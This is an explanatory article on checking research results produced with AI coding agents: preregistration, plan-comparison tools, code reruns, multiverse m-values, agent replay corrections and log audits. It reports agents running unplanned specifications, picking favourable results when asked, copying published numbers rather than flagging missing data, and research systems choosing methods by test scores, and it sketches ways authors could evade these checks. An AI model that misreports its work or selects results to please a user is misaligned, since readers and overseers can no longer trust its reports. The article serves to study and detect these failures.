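Honest reporting of every study could hardly produce 96%. The expected share of positive results depends on how many hypotheses are true and on the studies' power to detect real effects:

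share positive = (share true × power) + (share false × 0.05)

If half the hypotheses are true and power is 80%, the expected share of positive results is 42.5%, close to the figure for Registered Reports. To reach 96%, the studies would need at least 96% power even if every hypothesis were true.

Some kind of selection therefore almost certainly contributes to the 96%, but the gap of 52 percentage points does not show how large its effect is. Researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they consider doubtful. Many Registered Reports also repeat earlier studies whose findings may be wrong. According to the preprint version of *An excess of positive results*, leaving out direct replications raises the share of positive results in Registered Reports to 50%. The preprint also states that the study did not directly test whether the format reduces bias.

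The gap also combines p-hacking with the effect of null results that authors never submit or journals reject.

Parapsychology provides a useful comparison because most scientists believe the effects it studies do not exist. *Registered reports* examined 60 papers, mostly on claims such as extrasensory perception. In the Registered Reports, 11 of 131 statistical tests (8.4%) were significant, compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the other papers. If the effects do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant, and the figure for Registered Reports is statistically compatible with that.

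Evidence that ordinary preregistration lowers the share of positive results is mixed.

### Language models that compare the plan with the paper

Checking plans by hand is slow, and few people do it. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry information in the previous two years. Their free tool, RegCheck, does much of the work:

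1. The user supplies the registration and the paper, and the program extracts the text.
2. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome.
3. The program splits both documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then retrieves the passages closest in meaning to each chosen item.
4. A language model reads those passages and reports a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. It cites quotations that the user can check.

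Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. Its registered primary outcome was the change in a measure of blood sugar after 24 weeks, but the paper reported the share of patients who got below a cutoff. RegCheck flags the switch. It also flags that the trial enrolled 212 people instead of the planned 300, even though the paper explained the shortfall, so a person still has to decide which flags matter.

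RegCheck has no published accuracy figures yet. Its developers say it has generally been very accurate in their own use, but they advise users to verify everything. They plan to test whether it agrees with human raters as well as the raters agree with one another, because experts often disagree about what counts as a deviation.

Systematic reviewers may be among the first to use RegCheck widely. In uniAKTUELL's *Transparency in clinical trials*, Jamie Cummins explains that Cochrane reviewers, whose reviews inform many medical guidelines, are already supposed to compare papers with registrations but rarely do because it takes too long. The next version of the INSPECT-SR checklist will include RegCheck.

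Another tool's accuracy has been measured, though on an easier task. In *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026) compared the original ClinicalTrials.gov entries for 150 trials with the latest versions, which include the results. Three OpenAI models judged each outcome by majority vote. The tool found 195 of the 203 outcomes that researchers had removed and 422 of the 431 they had added. Among outcomes in both versions, it detected 97% of those that had changed, and 95% of its flags were correct.

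The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that flagged every outcome in this test would have been right 84% of the time (689 of the 821 outcomes really had changed). Based on the published figures, the tool appears to have wrongly flagged about 35 of the 132 unchanged outcomes, or roughly a quarter. Many of the real changes were harmless, since researchers had often just filled in a detail missing from the original entry.

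The people who judged the tool's accuracy could see one model's answers, which may have influenced them. Ying and colleagues expect journal articles to be harder, because the definition of an outcome may be spread across the text, tables and figures.

Running all three models is affordable, at about $2.23 per trial. Human checking would cost more, because people needed about 27 minutes per trial to evaluate one model's output. At that rate, 1,000 trials would take 450 hours.

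### Vague plans

A paper can't depart from a plan on details the plan leaves out. In a subset of 75 trials, Ying and colleagues found that only 12.8% of the outcomes in the original entries were completely defined. The researchers had specified for just 21.9% whether they would treat the outcome as a number, such as hours of sleep, or as a category, such as more or less than eight hours.

The earlier sleep example had 288 reasonable specifications. A plan to "test whether evening screen use is linked to sleep" is consistent with all of them. Naming one of the three sleep measures in the plan reduces the number to 96, and also naming one of the two screen measures reduces it to 48. An AI agent could run all 48 in minutes, and the researcher could report whichever result she liked without departing from her plan. To prevent this, the plan would also have to fix the age range, control variables,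 model and method of inference.

### Plans written after seeing the data

If the registry entry for a new clinical trial predates the first patient's enrolment, the researchers could not have seen the results when they wrote the entry.

That protection disappears when the data are already public. Anyone can download survey data, explore them for a month and then register a plan. The timestamp shows when the researcher uploaded the plan, but it can't show what she had already tried.

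Registered Reports have the same weakness. According to *Registered reports in forensic science*, authors who use existing data must submit their plan before they look at the data, but a journal usually has to take their word for it. Peer Community in Registered Reports, a platform that reviews such plans, gives each report a level of bias control. At level 6, none of the data existed until after the platform had accepted the plan, so a study of an existing public survey can't reach that level.

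A researcher could also register many plans privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that OSF makes preregistrations public after a delay. These measures help, but an AI agent might be able to reword the plans enough to avoid the duplicate check.

Researchers can restore the protection by planning their analysis before the data exist. The sleep researcher could let an agent search this year's survey as much as she likes, then register one specification for next year's. A chance result would probably not recur in a new sample of teenagers, but a confounded one might, for example if teenagers with stressful home lives both sleep less and use screens more every year.

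### How many specifications agents planned and ran

An AI agent can also depart from its own plan. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the number of specifications each written plan implied with the number the team or agent then ran. The figures cover 20 human teams and 20 runs of each agent in their immigration study.

| | Average planned | Average run | Range run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 9.8 | 15.9 | 1–54 |
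| Claude Code | 20.3 | 52.9 | 14–107 |
| Codex | 18.6 | 17.9 | 2–58 |

Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many specifications as it had planned. Codex matched its plans on average, but individual runs varied widely. Three produced only two specifications each, although every Codex plan implied at least 14.

Not all of the extra analyses are departures from the plan. Alizadeh and colleagues measured a plan's size by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of immigration measures, which gives 21 at most. This count left out any planned checks with different controls or samples. Running fewer analyses than planned is clearer evidence of departure, because two specifications cannot cover a plan for 14.

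Readers mainly need to know whether the paper reports everything the agent ran. An agent that runs 53 specifications after planning 20 gives its user 33 more results to choose from. In the earlier experiment, Claude Code's verdicts followed its instructions even when the plan included a decision rule.

### Preregistering for the next language model

Some studies use a language model to produce the data. For example, a researcher might ask a model to read people's food diaries and judge which of two days they ate less on. If she dislikes the answers, she can reword the prompt and try again within minutes. Ordinary preregistration does little to prevent this, because she can test different prompts first and then register the one whose answers she prefers.

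In June 2026, Thomas and colleagues proposed registering the analysis for a model that nobody has released yet:

1. The researcher develops her prompt and settings on current models.
2. She registers them, along with the statistical test and exact rules for which future models are eligible.
3. She waits for the first eligible model to come out.
4. She runs the registered analysis on that model.

During the period they studied, the median wait would have been about ten days.

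They tried the idea on two questions where they knew there was no effect to find. The first was what share of 100 peer reviews was AI-generated, and all the reviews dated from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available. The second was how often the later day had fewer calories in 100 pairs of food diary entries, which was true about half the time.

The team ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or chose the later day in at least 53% of the pairs.

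| Test | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Preregistered test, both questions | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

When the researchers built a real effect into the diary data, the next model detected it about as often as a rerun of the original model did, so the protocol did not seem to hide true findings.

However, the threshold for the diaries was very low. A model that guessed at random would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so it would fail to repeat a "hack" about 69% of the time, close to the observed 72.7%. A conventional significance test would require 59 out of 100, and only two of the diary results reached that. The experiment therefore shows mainly that lucky results tend not to recur, and it provides less evidence about prompts that reliably push models in one direction. Such prompts could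 still work after the wait, and four of the six models released after the team's preregistration still allowed at least one successful hack.

The protocol also covers only studies in which the model's answers are the data. A regression on survey data gives the same result whichever model writes the code, so waiting for a new model would not correct for a search through 100 specifications.

### The test paper with no plan and with a late plan

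Suppose first that the test paper's author didn't register a plan. No trial law required her to, because she was analysing a survey. RegCheck can't check her paper, because it needs a registration to compare with it. A cautious reviewer could treat her result as exploratory, but the same would apply to an honest survey paper without a plan.

Now suppose she waits until the agent has run its 100 specifications, chooses the one she likes and asks the agent to write a plan for it. She uploads the plan to AsPredicted. She can truthfully answer yes to the form's question about whether the data already exist, since the survey is public. A few weeks later she submits the paper.

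RegCheck would find no deviation in the outcome, sample or controls, because the plan describes the published analysis exactly. The match might make reviewers trust the paper more than if she had registered nothing. The agent's session log would show that the search came before the plan, but she does not have to submit it. If she had also written that she had not yet analysed the data, anyone with the log could prove this false.

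## Re-running the authors' data and code

Re-running an author's code shows whether it produces the numbers in her paper. A plan is weaker evidence because she could have written it to match the finished paper. Staff at some journals now run the analysis on another computer before publication and compare the output with the tables in the manuscript.

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, use three terms for different kinds of checking:

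- A result is reproducible if someone else can get it from the original data and methods.
- It is robust if it holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data.
- It is replicable if it appears again in new data.

A journal's rerun tests only the first of these. Confirmatory bias mainly threatens the other two.

### The American Economic Association's data editor

The American Economic Association, whose journals include the *American Economic Review*, began requiring authors to provide their data and code in 2004. According to Vilhuber and colleagues (2022), this made the data and code easier to get but did not necessarily make the results reproducible. In 2018 the association appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor, and his team started running the code before the journals finally accepted a paper.

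The check comes late in the process. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *AEA Jira workflow*, a manual for the people who do the reruns, explains that an editor has already accepted the paper conditionally. Under the American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy*, authors must then provide:

- the raw data, or directions for obtaining them if the authors can't publish them
- the code that turns the raw data into the dataset they analysed
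- the code that produces the results
- a README file that lists the software and running time, gives the steps, and explains which program produces which table or figure

According to the AEA Data Editor's *Guidance on testing replicability of code*, the team runs the code if it has the data, software and computing power. If not, it may ask an outside researcher who has access, or it may only read through the code. The authors receive a report, fix the problems and resubmit until the package is acceptable. If the numbers differ enough to change the conclusions, the data editor consults the journal's editor. The paper could then go back to its peer reviewers, but the guidance says this has never happened.

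The AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing* reports that the team handles about 400 articles a year, and has received 2,791 manuscripts and written 4,470 reports in total. If every manuscript got at least one report, 1,679 of the reports were follow-ups, so at most about 60% of manuscripts needed a second round. A second round doesn't mean that the numbers were wrong, because authors also have to supply missing files and clearer instructions. The data editor of *Economic Inquiry* warns authors in a letter on the WEAI website that code often works only on their own computers, for example because it refers to folders that exist nowhere else.

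Undergraduates do almost all of the AEA's reruns, after about 20 hours of training. The programme has employed 201 of them so far. Vilhuber expects the association to cut the programme's budget.

### Journals that require data and code

Nobody can rerun an analysis without the data, and most authors don't share them. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals. Authors had made data available for only 24% of them. The team assessed 143 papers for which it had data, some of which it had rebuilt from the original sources, and rated 53.6% of the papers as precisely reproducible.

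Journals can require authors to deposit their materials, and can also have someone run them. In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) used an AI-assisted system to rerun 384 papers published from 2010 to 2025, and examined what happened when three leading political science journals tightened their rules in 2015 and 2016. The share of papers that reproduced fully rose from 29.6% before the change to 79.8% after it.

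A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the new rules from other changes in the same years, such as data sharing becoming more common. But nearly all the failures to reproduce came from missing or restricted data, which suggests that access matters. When Xu and Yang could get the materials, 237 of 251 papers (94.4%) reproduced fully.

### Mass reproductions by the Institute for Replication

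The Institute for Replication recruits researchers to rerun published studies and then test whether the findings survive other analyses. Many of them take part in "replication games", one-day events where small teams each work on a paper in their own field. By late 2025 the institute had held 80 of these events, with more than 3,500 researchers.

In 2026, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues reported results for 110 papers from 12 economics and political science journals. Every journal required authors to share data and code, so the sample was favourable to reproduction. The teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, some data or code was missing, the code failed to run, or the output was inconsistent.

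A successful rerun can reproduce mistakes in the original data or code. The teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, including large numbers of duplicated observations and a mislabelled treatment variable. The journals' own checks either had not caught these errors or had not led to a correction before publication.

In separate robustness checks, the teams changed the analysis in ways they considered reasonable and recorded whether each significant estimate stayed significant in the same direction.

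| What the team changed | Estimates that stayed significant |
|---|---|
| Outcome variable | 45% |
| Sample | 64% |
| Control variables | 78% |
| Main explanatory variable | 78% |
| Any of the analysis choices | 72% |

The choice of outcome variable mattered most, although it was tested with only 96 estimates. It is also one of the easiest choices for an AI agent to vary.

The 28% that lost significance or changed direction can't be read as the share that were p-hacked, because a small change can push an honest estimate from just above the significance threshold to just below it. The median effect size in the reanalyses was 99% of the original, so some results may have lost significance because the new estimates were less precise. Selection for significant results probably contributed too, since published test statistics were much more common just above the threshold than just below it, and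 this jump disappeared in the reanalyses.

More experienced teams found lower robustness. They may be better at spotting weak points, in which case the average of 72% is too high. The institute also warns its teams against the opposite bias of searching for an analysis that makes a finding disappear.

This work takes much longer than a rerun. Teams spent an average of 13 active days on each paper, and the time varied widely.

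### Agents with and without the original code

AI agents can now do much of the mechanical work. In their immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues also asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce 72 coefficients from Brady and Finnigan's 2014 study of the same question. With the original code, both agents matched all 72. One significance marker differed, apparently because of a misprint in the published table.

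Without the code, Claude Code exactly matched fewer than 1% of the results on average, however much other information it had. Codex matched 1.1% when it had only a description of the methods and 39.4% when it had more detail about the model and results. But when the agents knew the model, they got the direction and significance of the findings right more than 91% of the time.

The paper and its supplement left out four small choices about how to handle the data, which could be found in the original script. One was how to treat the number 999,996, which one survey recorded for people who had not answered the income question. An analyst who overlooked this would give those people an income of almost a million. Reasonable guesses about the four choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

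A larger test is SocSci-Repro-Bench, which Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) introduced in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*. It has 221 tasks based on 54 papers, and a typical task is to reproduce one coefficient from a table. The researchers first ran each paper's code three times themselves and kept only results that matched the published ones every time. They added ten tasks with the necessary data missing, to which the correct answer was "No Data". They also removed titles and authors' names from the files.

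| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks answered correctly | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Papers with every task correct | 78.0% | 35.8% |
| Tasks for which the agent produced no answer | 0% | 17.8% |

Claude Code could fix missing software packages and wrong folder paths by itself, while Codex often could not. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and newer versions probably do better.

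The scores apply to packages known to work, so they don't show how agents would handle the messy files a data editor receives. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) covers case studies in networking, molecular simulation and genomics. An agent cut researchers' effort by an estimated factor of four to six for about $34 in fees, but the agent needed an expert's help with loosely organised genomics scripts.

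People may also become less careful when they work with AI. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94% of results, teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant 91%, and teams that let ChatGPT lead 37%. The experiment took place in 2024, so the 37% figure is out of date. The more lasting concern is that the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams, even though both reproduced about the same share of results.

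### When the checker expects the paper to be right

A good checker must be able to report that a result does not reproduce. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues tested this on the ten tasks with missing data. They gave the agents the code and remaining data either alone, with the published paper, or with the paper and a confirmatory prompt. That prompt told the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to those in the paper.

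| What the agent received | Claude Code: missing data detected | Codex: missing data detected |
|---|---|---|
| Code and available data | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, plus the paper and the confirmatory prompt | 70.0% | 60.0% |

The fall from 90% to 60% is therefore real, but it applies only to Codex. The researchers also describe a fall from 100% to 70% for Claude Code, but that compares the confirmatory prompt with a condition where the agent had no paper. Most of Claude Code's decline came from seeing the paper, and the prompt made it no worse. When the agents missed the problem, they tended to report the expected number from the paper as their own result.

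Each percentage is based on 30 attempts, with three runs of each of the ten tasks. Codex detected the missing data in 27 of 30 attempts before the confirmatory prompt and 18 of 30 after. Because the sample is small and repeats the same ten tasks, the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The prompt was also blunt. A journal would be more likely to ask an agent to "verify that these results reproduce", which the researchers didn't test.

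Even so, a journal could easily miss the problem, because overall accuracy went up. Codex's score on all 221 tasks rose from 62.1% with the code and data alone to 74.1% with the paper and the confirmatory prompt. The researchers suggest that the pressure to match the paper made Codex persist through errors. Copying could also explain some of the rise. The benchmark includes only results that match the published ones, apart from the ten tasks with missing data, so an agent that copied every answer from the paper and ran nothing could score about 95%:

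211 / 221 ≈ 95.5%

Suppose a journal receives 100 packages, and 15 of them do not reproduce the published results. An agent that detects 90% of those would miss one or two, while one that detects 60% would miss six. In the second case, the journal would certify six papers based on numbers that the agent may have copied from the papers.

The simplest protection is to keep the paper away from the agent that runs the code. A capable agent loses little accuracy this way, since access to the paper raised Claude Code's overall accuracy by only about one percentage point. Xu and Yang's system uses a similar separation. A language model directs the work and responds to errors, but fixed programs run the regressions and compare the rounded results with the published tables. A journal could also slip in some packages with missing data to see whether the checker notices.

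### Agents that choose their own method

Rerunning code is easier than deciding how to analyse the data. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) presents P-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well agents make that decision. Each of its 425 tasks gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset. The agent must choose a statistical test, run it and decide whether the result is significant. The correct answers come from published analyses and teaching materials that experts have checked.

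GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion on 92.9% of the easy tasks but only 58.3% of the hard ones, where random guessing would get 50%. It got both the right conclusion and a reasonably close p-value on only 30.5% of the hard tasks. The standard for "close" was fairly generous. If the correct p-value was 0.03, anything from about 0.008 to just under 0.05 would count.

The benchmark compares each answer with a single reference analysis, so some of the apparent errors may be defensible alternatives. Others are plainly mistakes, as when GPT-5.4 noticed a few extreme values in a cancer dataset, used an ordinary linear regression anyway and reported a false discovery.

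An agent's independent reanalysis can disagree with a paper because the agent made a mistake. Agreement can also be misleading. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) warns that a language model may match the original finding because it followed the paper closely, not because its analysis was more accurate.

### The test paper runs perfectly

The test paper's author could satisfy the AEA's rules without mentioning her other 99 specifications. The survey is public, so her agent can write a script that downloads the data, cleans them and runs the one regression in the paper. The AEA requires the code behind the published results, but not analyses that the authors ran and left out.

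A data editor who ran the script would get exactly the same estimate and correctly conclude that the paper reproduces. An AI checker that never saw the paper would reach the same conclusion, because the script's output matches the published estimate. The replication package might pass more easily than an honest researcher's, because an agent can fix broken folder paths and write clear instructions.

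A careless author may still leave a clue in the deposit. If a script prepares all three measures of sleep but analyses only one, an attentive reader would ask about the other two. But the author could ask the agent to delete the unused lines.

The code is more useful to a second analyst who doubts the finding. She can start from the same teenagers and change one choice at a time, such as replacing self-reported sleep with the wristband measure. If the link disappears, she knows the new measure is responsible. Without the script, the difference could come from an undocumented choice, such as how the author treated missing answers.

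She would still need to interpret a failed check carefully. In the institute's project, only 3.6% of papers kept all their significant results, and the average paper lost significance in 29% of the tests. If the sleep finding failed three checks out of ten, that would be typical for an economics paper. The result would also depend on which ten checks she chose, and a sceptic could pick the ones most likely to fail.

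## Sampling the analyses that were not reported

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable analysis, so a sceptic can't pick only the robustness checks most likely to fail. They often plot the results as a specification curve, which sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one, so readers can see where the published result falls.

Two newer methods test for selection directly. One applies this idea by sampling the analyses a researcher could have run and measuring how unusual her result is among them. The other examines the session log of what her agent ran.

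### A multiverse for 324 finance papers

Building a multiverse by hand is slow, but AI agents can now do it for hundreds of papers. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) studied 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, events such as new state laws that affect some firms and not others. Agents rebuilt each paper's data, tried to reproduce its main estimate and listed the choices behind that estimate. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options between them. The agents then combined the options for the four to eight most important choices, which gave a median of 192 specifications per paper and 62,409 in total.

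On average, a claim kept its published direction and a p-value below 0.10 in only 25% of its specifications. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both conditions.

These figures do not measure p-hacking. The agents reproduced only 42% of the main estimates, and for 77 papers they substituted other data for at least one source. Claims they could reproduce held up in 41% of specifications, compared with 14% for the rest. Gao and Xiao also caution that a real effect can lose significance in some specifications, because some options make the estimate noisier and others change what it measures.

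Among the reproduced claims, support fell as the analysis moved further from the original. The original specification supported the claim in 81% of cases, compared with 64% for specifications with one change and 47% for those with three or more. Selective reporting would produce this pattern, but so would authors choosing the best method for their question.

Access to data was a bigger obstacle than computing. The researchers considered 620 papers and completed 324. Of the rest, 119 needed restricted, proprietary or hand-collected data, and 109 used available data that the team did not have. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, report that their agent-run multiverses took hours of agent time and cost tens of dollars per paper.

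### The m-value

Miao and colleagues reduce a result's position in the multiverse to one number. The m-value is the probability that a reasonable analysis drawn from the analysis space gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × min(share of analyses at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

If there are 1,000 reasonable analyses of screens and sleep, and 30 of them give an estimate at or below the published one, the m-value is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. The doubling accounts for equally extreme results in the other direction, as in a two-sided test.

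An m-value describes how a result varies when the same data are analyzed in different ways, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary if the same analysis were run on new data. If an honest researcher's specification is a random draw from the analysis space, her m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it will be below 0.05 one time in 20.

Nobody has a list of every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues use agents to sample them:

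1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs about the question, plus a neutral one.
2. Twenty agents work under each description, in the ten-round format of the earlier experiment, and log every specification.
3. A filter removes specifications without a usable estimate and standard error.
4. Other agents critique, revise and review what is left, and drop any specification with a serious error.
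5. The remaining results form the reference distribution, and the researchers compare published results with it.

Sixty runs on the immigration and welfare question produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained. The runs cost $1.68 each, or about $100 in total, and the same reference distribution can be reused for every paper on this question that uses this dataset.

The middle 95% of the 4,392 results had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same survey could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Measured in effect sizes, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis.

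One human analysis, from a team with anti-immigration views, had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03. Half of 0.03 is the share in one tail:

0.015 × 4,392 ≈ 66

About 66 of the agents' analyses were therefore at least that extreme in the same direction. This estimate is less precise than one from 4,392 independent specifications would be, because the specifications came from only 60 runs and those within a run are similar.

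### Human results in the tails

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 specifications that the 42 human teams had reported. If the teams had drawn them at random from the reference distribution, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. The researchers consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

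The excess is also consistent with people and agents working differently. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of model that the agents never tried. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, 150 agents made the same kinds of choices as human analysts but varied over a narrower range. Honest human results will look extreme when compared with a distribution that is too narrow. A few teams that each reported many unusual specifications could also account for much of the excess.

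### Results that escape the flag

The m-value flags only results near the ends of the distribution, and a highly significant result may not be near either end. On the immigration question, a z-statistic of −4 has a p-value of about 0.00006, but its m-value is above 0.05 because it lies between −5.3 and 2.9. This holds even if the researcher discarded 99 weaker results to get it.

Of the agents' significant results, 16.7% had m-values below 0.05. This suggests that someone who stopped searching at the first significant result would escape the flag roughly five times in six.

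Greedier selection is easier to catch. Suppose a researcher draws 100 independent specifications from the reference distribution and reports the lowest estimate. The m-value flags her if that estimate is in the bottom 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of the 100 is that low is:

1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92%

If an author reports the fifth-lowest result instead, the chance that the check flags it drops to about 11%. Real specifications are correlated, so these percentages are only a guide, but the weakness is general. A careful author could spend $100 to build her own reference distribution, then report the most convenient result that passes the check.

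In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, the immigration survey and a request from an imaginary researcher at a pro-immigration think tank who wanted to lead a briefing with the most compelling finding. The agent ran the same regression on six outcomes and chose support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". Its z-statistic was −2.63. About 12% of 811 analyses by agents with favourable, hostile and neutral prompts had a z-statistic that low or lower, so the m-value was 0.23. The agent's selection of the result is explicit in the log but is not apparent from the m-value.

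### Who chooses the reference distribution?

The m-value depends on which analyses go into the comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues note that adding agents with extremely anti-immigration prompts could make a previously unusual negative result look ordinary. For example, if 20 of 1,000 analyses are as low as the published one, the m-value is 0.04. Adding 500 analyses from more extreme agents, 50 of them that low, raises it to 0.09:

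2 × 70 / 1,500 ≈ 0.09

The published paper is no longer flagged, although neither the paper nor its data has changed. An author and a critic could each choose a set of prompts that gives the answer they want.

The instructions also limit what the agents explore. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that Miao and colleagues told their agents to vary seven kinds of choice, such as the outcome and the sample. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents more freedom, about a third of the 1,120 analysis decisions recovered from the agents' work did not fit a fixed list of categories. If a result depends on a small data-cleaning decision that no agent varies, the reference distribution will not show how much that decision matters.

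Miao and colleagues accept that an m-value is meaningful only relative to a stated reference distribution, and they want anyone who reports one to fix and publish the agents, prompts and review rules. They also rebuilt the distribution with Codex in place of Claude Code, and the two versions agreed on whether to flag a human result 93% of the time. That figure overstates the method's stability, because a version that never flagged anything would have agreed with the original 86.5% of the time. The two sets of m-values also ranked the human results in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93), which is better evidence of stability.

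Another problem is that newer models can give different results. Gunsilius and colleagues reran the experiment on opposing beliefs with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in the original study, they found much the same split: 13 of 18 agents with the anti-immigration prompt reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with the opposite prompt reported significant positive ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in the direction of its assigned belief. They also noticed that a supplementary figure in the original paper implies a gap of 4.2 between the two groups' average z-statistics, not the 5.7 given in the main text.

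This is good news about one kind of prompt, but newer agents can still select results under others. When the researchers asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding" in simulated data with no effects at all, it reported a significant result for 97 of 99 datasets. The change also weakens the sampling procedure, which uses opposing beliefs to send agents into different parts of the analysis space. If newer models ignore those beliefs, the reference distribution may cover less of that space.

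### A typical result can be wrong

Even a perfect reference distribution would show only whether a result is unusual. Suppose evening screen use shortens sleep by making teenagers go to bed later. An analysis that controls for bedtime compares teenagers who went to bed at the same time, which removes the effect the researcher wants to measure. If 283 of her 288 specifications control for bedtime, the other five will probably give the largest effects. Their m-values would then be at most 2 × 5 / 288 ≈ 0.035, so the method would flag the five correct analyses.

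The opposite can happen too. If no variable measures stress at home, the effect of stress may appear as an effect of screens in every specification, and the typical result will then be wrong.

*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) recommends running a multiverse only within causal assumptions that someone is prepared to defend. When it applied this rule to three well-known multiverses, a finding in one of them no longer looked fragile. Someone who knows the subject has to judge which assumptions are defensible before an m-value means much, so the check requires expert judgement as well as the $100 of computing.

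### Replaying the agent on part of the data

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a test that needs no reference distribution. It estimates how strongly the agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

1. Run the reported analysis on many random subsets of the data, and separate the subsets where its p-value is at least as small as the published one from the rest.
2. Give a fresh copy of the agent the original prompt and one subset. Repeat this for many subsets of both kinds.
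3. Count how often the agent chooses the published analysis again.

If the agent chooses it equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice and the p-value can stand. Otherwise, the correction is:

corrected p = p × (chance of choosing the analysis when it looks this good / overall chance of choosing it)

For the think-tank request, the agent was given 500 subsets where the same analysis looked at least as significant as before, and chose it in 79. It chose it in 32 of the 500 subsets where the analysis looked less significant. The agent was therefore 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis when the result was favourable as it was overall. Adjusting for this raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.0299, so the finding remained significant.

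The researchers also tested the method on simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect. The agents reported significant results 98% of the time, and the correction, using 640 replays for each analysis, reduced this to 5.1%, close to the intended 5%. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the data contained an effect that an analysis planned in advance would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected an effect about half the time with 240 replays.

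The method assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without seeing any results and did not change it, so it cannot correct for a person who reads 100 results and picks one. It also requires the real prompt. An author could instead submit a different prompt that names the specification she chose. Every replay would then choose that specification, and her p-value would not change.

### What an auditor finds in a transcript

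The session log shows what a researcher tried, so a reader does not have to estimate it. The best test of reading such logs is the AI audit by Bertran and colleagues. The table shows the share of each model's runs that the auditor rejected.

| Model that ran the analysis | Neutral prompt | Prompt to seek support | Stronger prompt to seek support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 39% | 32% |
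| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 41% | 48% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 29% | 82% | 84% |
| All four | 23% | 53% | 57% |

The auditor noted overstated conclusions, estimates of the wrong quantity and searches through specifications much more often in the runs it rejected than in the others. Other grounds for rejection included invented results and missing measures of uncertainty.

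The auditor checked general quality, including whether the methods were suitable, whether there were robustness checks and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. None of its scoring criteria covered how many results the analyst had left out, so many rejections had nothing to do with bias. If 100 of 1,000 papers came from prompts to seek support, the auditor would reject about 55 of them at these rates, along with 207 of the other 900. Only about one rejection in five would then involve a one-sided search.

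Between 43% and 47% of the runs told to seek support still passed. In the football and programming datasets, their p-values remained lower overall than those from the other prompts.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the logs add to the paper. They studied two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up without human help. Both favoured methods that scored well on the test data, which researchers are supposed to set aside for a final check. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues swapped the test scores so that the method with the worst training results appeared to do best in the final test. One system chose that method 49% of the time after the swap and never before it.

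A language model then looked for this kind of selective reporting in 200 projects, half of which had it.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with selective reporting that the model flagged | 32% | 67% |
| Other projects that it wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |

Given only the paper, the model did little better than guessing. Adding the logs and code doubled the share of cases it caught and barely changed the false-alarm rate. But a false-alarm rate of 27% is far too high for a journal to act on a flag without a person checking it. The model was a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models would probably do better.

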